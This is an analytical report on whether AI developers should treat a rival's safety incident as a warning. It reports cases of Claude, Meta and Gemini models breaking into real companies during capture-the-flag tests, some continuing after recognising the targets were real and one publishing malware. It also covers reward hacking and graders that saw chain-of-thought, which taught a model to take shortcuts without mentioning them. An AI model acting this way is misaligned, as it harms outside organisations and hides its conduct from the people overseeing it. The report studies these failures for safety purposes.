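The developer should also recreate the conditions in which the model could have learned the fault, including the format of the training tasks and any inoculation prompt. It can look up what was in its training data, while an outside tester would have to guess that a topic such as fishing trips matters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) can help with choosing prompts. It found that the prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour most strongly put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity of internal state predicted a prompt's strength better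 than similarity of wording did. Both methods still depend on knowing what to look for, and Anthropic lists the need to know the unwanted behaviour in advance as a limitation of inoculation.

Changing a model's instructions between training and testing can make a treatment look more effective than it is. Researchers train an inoculated model with a special prompt and test it without that prompt, so some of its improvement may come from being in an unfamiliar situation. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examine seven inoculation set-ups and warn that researchers can misread the results if they don't control for this effect. A fairer comparison would also change the untreated model's instructions between training and testing.

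What a model says it believes is much weaker evidence. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating in training as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They hoped this would work like an inoculation prompt, but without needing a prompt during later training. The model seemed convinced, as it spoke well of cheating, applied the idea to related situations and defended it when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five.

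That failure suggests a more demanding test, which is to train the model further and see how it responds. A developer could train copies of its protected and unprotected models on tasks with a loophole, count how many training steps each takes to start cheating, and check whether the cheating spreads. If the protected copy starts cheating just as quickly, the protection was shallow, and the next round of training could undo it in the released model too.

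## What did developers find when a rival's incident made them check?

In the week after a rival reports a failure, a developer can search its own records for the same behaviour. This is simpler than testing whether a protection will survive further training, which takes time and computing power. If rivals' incidents are worth heeding, developers that search should often find examples.

Two series of disclosures in 2026 give a rough test of whether one developer's incident should warn others. The first followed OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In the second, developers disclosed that they had accidentally let training rewards depend on what their models wrote in their reasoning.

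### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July, two days after the announcement, the company began looking for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 runs where this could have happened, and by the next day it had found three incidents. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had not noticed any of them at the time, and neither had the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July, when it published its findings.

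All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could look.

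The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and kept going after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

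OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check a place where its own systems happened to have a different fault.

### Meta, Google and a fourth Claude incident

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey, reporting for Reuters, quote Irregular calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. It's less clear how Meta found out. Its comment came the same day another news outlet, The Information, reported the breach, and the Reuters report mentions no search of past tests like Anthropic's.

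In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had gained access to protected systems at three companies during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Rankiteo, a site that tracks security breaches, attributes this to a configuration error that exposed the model to the internet. Google's confirmation came about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but the timing alone doesn't show that the disclosure led to it.

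Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting records for METR to examine. In August, it noticed a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

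The company then widened its search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but much less informative about cheating inside a sealed environment, which might leave no sign for the first pass to flag.

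| Developer | Made public | What led to the discovery | What came to light | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure | Three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April | Open internet connection in Irregular's test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | Unclear | One model hacked one company | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | September | Unclear | One model accessed systems at three companies | Configuration error in an Irregular exercise |
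| Anthropic | September | Collecting records for METR | A fourth incident, from January | Open internet connection in a test by the same contractor |

### One contractor, several developers

Within two months of OpenAI reporting a break-in, three of its largest rivals had reported break-ins too. These reports are weaker evidence than they first seem that developers have the same failures, because the incidents at all three rivals happened in tests by the same contractor, and each company blamed a faulty configuration. The three incidents are closer to one mistake that affected three customers than to three independent signs of a problem with how developers train models.

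The Meta and Anthropic cases may have involved the same exercise. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, Meta's model was supposed to attack a fictional company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Opus 4.7 had made the same error.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI belongs in this group. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) includes OpenAI among the companies whose models compromised outsiders during tests with Irregular. That account doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI ran. Pardesi and colleagues also contrast OpenAI's case with the two they trace to Irregular. Semafor may have confused the cases or had a different OpenAI test in mind.

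Whether a company used the same contractor matters more here than whether it trained its models in a similar way. Irregular's customers had good reason to check their tests as soon as Anthropic published, even if their training was completely different, but companies that had never used Irregular had less reason to expect this particular fault. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

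The open connection explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked real companies. In a separate case that didn't involve Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges, so those actions can't be blamed on a contractor's mistake.

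### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. The company reasoned that its models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told they were in a simulation. It was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it identified its target as real.

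By 31 August, Anthropic had blamed both its operational security and the models. The models may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic went further and judged the behaviour misaligned.

The July account had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote again and again that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. For the September assessment, Anthropic tested that belief in several ways:

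- It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions.
- It edited the record just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays.
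- It inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet. The model then never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- It reminded the model to attack only the systems named in its task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time.

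Mythos 5 became more cautious only when it had unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. If it had attacked only because it believed the internet was simulated, it should have become more cautious as the evidence grew stronger. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

The reassuring result from July also looked weaker. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from various points, the model kept attacking its target in most replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised it.

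These replays are limited because AI models did much of the grading and Anthropic couldn't fully recreate the original environment. It also started many replays partway through an attack, which may have encouraged the model to continue. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions of the same replay more than the individual percentages, and most of the evidence above consists of such comparisons. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

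#### What other developers could have concluded in July

The July account was partly right. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been sealed. But a rival that accepted the July account would have asked its contractors whether they had left any connections open. Only the September account gave it a reason to test whether its own model would ignore signs that it was harming real people.

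News coverage spread the first version widely. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, an NPR story published within days, put Anthropic's incidents under a heading that blamed human error. This accurately summarized what Anthropic had said, but anyone who read only that story would have missed the finding that matters most to other developers.

OpenAI had also revised its first explanations of the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face incident, so such revisions seem to be a pattern. First accounts tend to be more accurate about what happened than about why. Anthropic's description of the six runs it had found remained accurate because it came from records of what the models did, but its explanation changed within weeks, and its first count of incidents was too low.

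In its September account, Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had missed misalignment this severe. Like OpenAI's admissions about its own failures, the account is easier to believe because it makes the company look worse.

### Rewards that reached the models' reasoning

Anthropic's July mistake was trusting what a model wrote in its reasoning. The second series of disclosures involves a training fault that can make such reasoning less trustworthy.

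Monitors that read a model's reasoning are more reliable if training doesn't reward or penalise that reasoning. Suppose a grader marks down any answer whose reasoning includes "I'll just copy the expected result". The model could learn to avoid the penalty either by not copying or by copying without mentioning it. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the graders that decide rewards.

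#### Who disclosed what, and when

Anthropic was the first of the three to disclose this fault in 2026, in the spring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. Anthropic traced the fault to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. In April it stopped changing those environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software with new safeguards against accidentally exposing the reasoning.

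After Anthropic, OpenAI also found that some graders had been able to see its models' reasoning during past training. It found this by running a system it had built to detect such faults automatically. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. Some outside researchers had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding Anthropic's mistake.

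Google published its figures in October in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from one small training run that wasn't part of any production model. They show what the fault can do to a model, but don't measure how widespread it was in the training of Google's products.

The order of the disclosures is clear, but there's no good evidence that one prompted the next. OpenAI may have built its detector because of Anthropic's experience, or may have been planning it anyway. Redwood Research credits the discovery to the detector and doesn't mention any influence from a rival. For Google, too, the order is the only evidence. The disclosures are therefore better evidence that several developers can make the same mistake than that developers act on each other's warnings.

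The percentages are also hard to compare. Anthropic's 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% count different things, and neither shows how much the exposed reasoning affected the scores. Exposing 8% of episodes to a grader that ignores the reasoning could do less harm than exposing 1% to a grader that penalizes any mention of cheating.

#### What the mistake did to the models

OpenAI concluded that its mistake probably hadn't made its models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and the models' results on a test of how well others can monitor them stayed about the same. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused.

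The remaining worry is about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marks it down each time. Across the whole of training, the share of attempts affected would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%,

or 15 in a million. OpenAI's measurements would probably miss an effect that small. But a frontier model may go through so much reinforcement learning that 15 in a million would still be enough to teach it to keep quiet. The reviewer thought it unlikely that OpenAI's models had learned to hide such things, and put the probability at about 3%. Anyone who wants to check the estimate would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which is commercially sensitive.

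Google's results show that the effect can be large. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that, in the run Google examined, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used words related to hacking, fell by 61% during training, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

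Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a fixed number of tasks at the start of training. It would have taken 112 of them without mentioning it. If the total then rose by 26%, the model would have taken 1,260 by the end, 459 of them without mentioning it, roughly four times as many as at the start. This is only an illustration, since features associated with cheating aren't an exact count of cheats. But a developer that measured progress by how often the model mentioned hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

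In a comparable run where the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. That makes it fairly likely that the misplaced penalty caused the drop. A single small run and one comparison can't show how strong the effect would be in a frontier model.

Google's result is consistent with OpenAI's. Google penalized shortcuts, which are easier to catch when a model openly discusses them. The reasoning seems to have had little effect on the scores from OpenAI's graders. Two developers can make the same mistake and get different results, depending on what the graders that saw the reasoning were scoring.

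The shared cause is a routine practice that is easy to get wrong. Developers use AI graders in many training environments, and exposing the reasoning in just a few of them is enough to cause the problem. A developer can have this fault without sharing any code, data or contractor with the rival that reported it. Even a developer's own experience may not be enough of a warning, since Anthropic had found a smaller version of the fault in Opus 4.6 before it discovered that a separate error had affected 8% of episodes.

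### What a successful search can show

Of these discoveries, only Anthropic's July review is well documented as a search made because of a rival's incident, and it did find something. The other cases are suggestive, but it isn't clear that a rival's incident prompted them.

Published reports also don't show how often these searches find something, because a company that finds nothing has little reason to announce it. Suppose ten developers run tests like these and four report break-ins. Outsiders can't tell whether only those four searched, in which case every search found break-ins, or all ten did, in which case 40% found them. The companies in both series are large American developers under heavy public scrutiny, so their results may be weak evidence about developers elsewhere.

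The companies also searched for only some of the problems that might worry a rival. Anthropic looked for internet access, and OpenAI looked for graders that could see the reasoning. Software can check hundreds of millions of records for either. Neither company looked for sycophancy in these searches, and it is much harder to find this way because flattery leaves no clear marker, such as a web address, in the record. The success of these searches is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would have found by searching for flattery after the GPT-4o update.

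A search this large might also have found something whenever Anthropic ran it. The April incident, for example, was already there to find in June, before OpenAI announced anything. OpenAI's disclosure was useful because it made Anthropic look, even if it wasn't good evidence about Claude. The result supports checking after a rival's incident, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's incident made a fault at Anthropic much more likely.

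#### Is there a common cause in training?

None of the searches was designed to find out whether these problems have a common cause in how developers train their models. Anthropic looked for a common cause separately, and its results are mixed.

In August, Anthropic described an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had judged vulnerable to cheating. It then put the model in simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public versions of Claude misbehaved as much.

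This is better evidence of a shared cause than anything the searches found, because Anthropic compared the same model before and after the training. OpenAI had also traced its agents' cheating partly to training that rewarded it. During its spring overhaul, Anthropic also flagged more than 10% of the environments in its own production mix for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

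An experimental model trained on a concentrated set of flawed environments shows what can happen, but real training mixes such environments with many sound ones. Anthropic believes its effort to find and repair flawed environments is a major reason its released models behave better than the experimental one. If so, two developers could both have flawed environments and still produce models that behave very differently.

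The biased reasoning is harder to explain. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series without finding a definite root cause. It found biased reasoning in records from reinforcement learning, but the behaviour didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour made it less common. So there's some evidence that the recklessness has a training cause that other developers could share, but there isn't yet such evidence for the biased reasoning.

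Newer Claude models also did better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A difference that large within one company makes it risky to assume that another company's model would behave like Mythos 5. But 30% is far too high to assume that a newer model is safe. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

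Irregular's records may allow a better comparison. The contractor tested models from at least three developers in environments with the same kind of fault. Among the runs in which the connection was open, it could count how often each model left outside systems alone, attacked them by mistake, or carried on after recognising that they were real. Similar rates across developers would make a common tendency more likely, while widely different rates on the same exercises would make the developers' own choices the more likely explanation.

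## How have other fields decided whether a fault is shared between makers?

Software engineers, drug regulators and aviation authorities had to decide long before AI developers did whether a fault in one maker's product was a warning about other makers' products. They often had better evidence, such as trials with thousands of patients or failure counts from identical tests.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

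In the 1970s, engineers began proposing N-version programming to make critical software more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, and a computer would run all the versions and go with the majority. The case for it relied on the versions failing independently. If they did, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million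 randomly generated inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In the researchers' first analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

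Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote them as saying that the programming had been "casual", the acceptance test too short and the task too small to allow much diversity. In the critics' own experiment, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

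Knight and Leveson replied that two different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA team hadn't reported how often this happened. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities did test for independence and also found that the programs didn't fail independently. The critics may have been right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, but they had no data showing this. Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the critics.

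In the 1986 experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.07% of inputs for single programs to about 0.004%. So separate development reduced shared failures but did not come close to removing them. Building a product without any contact with a rival gives a company only weak reason to think it avoided the rival's mistakes.

#### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

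P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The chance of a joint failure is the square of the average failure rate plus this variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

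Suppose each version has a 10% chance of failing on a tenth of the inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails 1% of the time on average, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.01% of the time. They actually fail together 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of the time. The difference of 0.09 percentage points is the variance in failure probability across inputs. If one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version has a 10% chance of failing on it rather than 1%.

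Littlewood and Miller extended this to teams that use different methods, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative when different inputs are hard for each. In the example above, suppose method B also has a 10% chance of failing on a tenth of the inputs, but only half of those are hard for A. The chance of a joint failure drops from 0.1% to 0.05%. If none of them are hard for A, the versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

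Two companies can therefore use very different methods and still share failures if the same inputs are hard for both methods. Littlewood and colleagues expected this covariance in difficulty to be positive in most real projects, and warned engineers to measure it rather than assume it is low.

#### AI models as programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

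Using a different company's tool did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those written with different tools. But none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired AI-written programs with programs that people had written years before AI coding tools became common, in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. On one of three tasks, some of these pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. People had struggled with about three-quarters of that task's test cases, while commercial AI models rarely failed on them. Two companies' AI models probably differ from each other much less than either differs from a human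 programmer.

Models can share failures without sharing training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan took the difficulty of each question into account in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), much of this extra agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so when they compared only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them got wrong was treated as hard, and the models no longer seemed unusually alike. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added models from other companies.

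It may be possible to measure how much two models have in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their outputs compressed together, since texts with similar patterns compress better. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, but the correlation was modest (−0.22).

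Shared difficulty is as good a reason as shared training for a developer to worry that its model will fail where a rival's did, so the developer doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. The explanation matters more when the developer is deciding whether to change its own training.

Other fields' methods apply to sycophancy and reward hacking only if the same situations bring out the behaviour in different companies' models. Thaman's results fit this condition, since all 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. The evidence is weaker for sycophancy, because Huang and Cai found that a sibling model's behaviour only roughly predicted when Tülu 3 would give in.

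AI developers also aren't as separate as the students were, because they train on the output of each other's models. Their models could therefore share more failures than the difficulty of the tasks alone would explain. A faulty program usually fails every time it gets the same input, but a model may cheat on one attempt and not the next, so trying a rival's examples once is a poor test of whether a developer's own model has the same fault.

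### Harms that belong to a class of drugs

Drug regulators have to decide whether a harm comes from one drug or from its whole class, usually a group of drugs that work in the same way. The best-known class harm involves Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which blocks an enzyme called COX-2. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 patients found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems.

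Blocking COX-2 also reduces a substance that helps prevent clots, so researchers had reason to suspect the related drugs. Within months, a trial of celecoxib found more heart problems at higher doses, and a trial of valdecoxib found more in patients recovering from heart surgery. In April 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that all three drugs raised the risk and that it couldn't rank them on the available evidence.

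The FDA then also required its strongest warning on older prescription painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen, although it had no long-term placebo trials of them. US rules require a warning on a drug's label once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a serious harm, even without proof. But the FDA didn't treat every drug in the class alike. It asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, partly because of rare but severe skin reactions, and let celecoxib stay on the market. In a later trial of about 24,000 patients, moderate doses of celecoxib caused no more heart problems than ibuprofen or naproxen.

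Other harms were far worse with one drug than with the rest of its class. All statins, which lower cholesterol, can occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. Bayer withdrew one statin, cerivastatin, in August 2001 after reports of 31 deaths in the United States. Reports of fatal cases were far more frequent for cerivastatin than for any other statin, especially at high doses or in combination with gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. The FDA left the other statins on sale.

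Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, damaged some patients' livers. The FDA had it withdrawn in March 2000, once two newer drugs of the same class appeared to offer the same benefits with less danger to the liver.

| Drug | Harm measured | With the drug | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | Clotting problems, per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 with placebo |
| Celecoxib, high dose | Heart failure, heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease | 3.4% of patients | 1.0% with placebo |
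| Cerivastatin | Hospital treatment for muscle breakdown, per 10,000 patient-years | 5.34 | 0.44 with three other statins |
| Troglitazone | Liver enzymes above three times the normal limit | 1.9% of patients | 0.6% with placebo |
| Pioglitazone, same class as troglitazone | Same liver measure | 0.26% of patients | 0.25% with placebo |

The statin figures come from a 2004 study by the FDA's David Graham and colleagues, which found only 24 cases, so the twelvefold difference is a rough estimate. The difference still shows that a whole class of drugs can share a harm that is much worse in one of them. Other statins can also damage muscle, so if regulators had asked only whether the harm was shared, they might have withdrawn useful drugs.

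Which drugs share a fault can also depend on the harm. At first, the FDA recommended regular liver tests as a precaution for patients on the two drugs related to troglitazone. It relaxed this advice as evidence accumulated that they were much safer for the liver than troglitazone, whose use had ended because of liver damage. But both drugs made patients retain fluid, which can cause heart failure, and in 2007 the FDA put its strongest warning on both for that risk.

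An AI developer following this approach would consider flattery and cheating separately, even if the same rival had reported both. It would look for a plausible mechanism that its model shares with the rival's, then compare how often the two models misbehave on the same test. Thaman's benchmark is a small version of this comparison. But developers that report incidents rarely say how many runs they checked, so outsiders usually can't calculate a rate. Anthropic's July review is an exception, though it covered only one kind of incident.

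Drug classes are also better defined than groups of AI models. Two COX-2 drugs block the same enzyme, while two models trained by reinforcement learning may have had very different rewards. A pill sold today contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, but a developer can update its model every few weeks, so a test result for one version may be weak evidence about the next.

### Aircraft that share a design

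US aviation law has a more precise test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict a product, when it finds that:

1. an unsafe condition exists in the product; and
2. the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design.

The FAA can issue a safety directive for all aircraft that share a type design, meaning the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define a product, without finding the fault in each one. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor data triggered software that repeatedly pushed its nose down. Within ten days, the FAA issued an emergency directive covering the 737 MAX 8 and MAX 9 aircraft on the US register, whether or not they had had a problem. The directive didn't cover Airbus aircraft,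 which had a different design and didn't use that software.

A directive can still affect several aircraft makers, because the FAA also issues directives for engines, propellers and other equipment. For example, the General Electric CF6-80C2 engine has been used on aircraft from Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. A directive about that engine applies whichever company built the aircraft.

The test doesn't work as well for a danger that comes from a common approach to design. In 1996, a fuel tank explosion on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, killed all 230 people on board. Investigators never established for certain what ignited the fuel vapour. Other airliners had different fuel tanks, but their makers had also relied on keeping ignition sources out of tanks that could contain flammable vapour.

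In 2001, an FAA rule gave the makers of large airliners 18 months to review their own fuel tank designs. The FAA required this even of makers whose tanks had not exploded, without declaring all their tanks unsafe. The reviews led to many directives for particular aircraft.

Copies of one AI model fit the idea of a type design well because they contain exactly the same numbers. But they can still behave differently with different instructions and software. OpenAI found that its product set-up greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure. A fault in Irregular's test environment is more like a fault in an engine, because it could affect any developer that used the environment.

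Two models trained separately by different companies would normally count as different designs, so a strict version of the FAA's test would let a developer ignore a rival's failure even if both companies had rewarded results in the same careless way. The fuel tank rule is a closer fit for such cases.

Both approaches depend on knowing what a product is made of. The FAA approves type designs and can find out which aircraft use a given engine. No authority has a similar record of the datasets, rewards and contractors behind each AI model. Even the developer may not know which of its model's behaviors came from another company's model.

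## How much confidence should an unaffected model lose?

Suppose developer A finds that its coding model often fakes its results on long tasks. Developer B trains its model in a similar way and has never seen its model do this. B can't measure the chance that its model has the same fault, but it can calculate the chance that its assumptions imply. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

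### A worked example

B starts with three assumptions:

- There is a 10% chance that a training method both companies use tends to produce the fault.
- If the method does, each developer's model has the fault with a probability of 50%. The rest escape because of their developers' own choices.
- If the method doesn't, each developer's model still has a 2% chance of getting the fault some other way.

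In 100,000 hypothetical versions of the industry, the shared method would produce the fault in 10,000, and B's model would have it in 5,000 of those. B's model would also have it in 1,800 of the other 90,000. That makes 6,800 in total, so B's model has a 6.8% chance of being faulty.

A's report rules out every version in which A's model is sound. That leaves 6,800 versions, 5,000 with the shared cause and 1,800 without it. B's model is also faulty in half of the 5,000, which is 2,500, and in 2% of the 1,800, which is 36. B's model is therefore faulty in 2,536 of the 6,800 remaining versions, or 37.3%. B's model hasn't changed, but the probability of a shared cause has risen from 10% to about 74%.

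B has also tested its model and found nothing. Suppose the test detects the fault in 80% of faulty models and never raises a false alarm. Before A's incident, the test would have missed the fault in 1,360 of the 6,800 versions where B's model has it, and passed all 93,200 sound models. A model that passed therefore had a 1.4% chance of being faulty (1,360 in 94,560). After the incident, the test misses 507 of the 2,536 faulty models and passes all 4,264 sound ones, so the chance rises to 10.6%. That is higher than the 6.8% chance for an untested model before the incident.

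### When the test loses credibility too

The 10.6% figure is correct only if the test catches 80% of faulty models, as B thought. B should doubt that it does if A's model passed a similar test before anyone noticed the fault. If the test catches only 30%, it misses 1,775 of the 2,536 faulty models, and B's figure rises to 29.4%.

A cut that large can be reasonable. Suppose B had thought its test was eight times as likely to catch 90% of such faults as to catch none, which gives an average sensitivity of 80%. A test that catches none was certain to miss A's fault, while one that catches 90% had a 10% chance of missing it. After one miss, the odds are therefore 5 to 4 that the test catches none, and its average sensitivity falls to 40%. If the same test misses the fault at a second company, for unrelated reasons, the average falls below 7%.

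In their checklist for safety cases, Barrett and colleagues say that a developer should reassess its confidence in its own method when it learns that comparable methods have failed to bring out an ability. Their example concerns dangerous cyber capabilities, but the reasoning also applies to sycophancy and reward hacking. The offline tests that GPT-4o did well on before its April 2025 update didn't measure sycophancy, so a rival relying on similar tests should have assumed they had almost no chance of detecting it.

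Sensitivity also depends on how often the fault appears and how many times the developer looks. If a faulty model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance of catching it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Thaman found that models cheated in an average of 8.1% of runs when they completed five full-sized tasks in sequence, but in only 2.3% when the five tasks were small. For a model with those rates, 20 runs would have an 82% chance of revealing cheating at least once on the full-sized tasks and a 37% chance on the small ones. A developer that chose the small-task test because it was less expensive could easily believe, wrongly, that it was also the more sensitive one.

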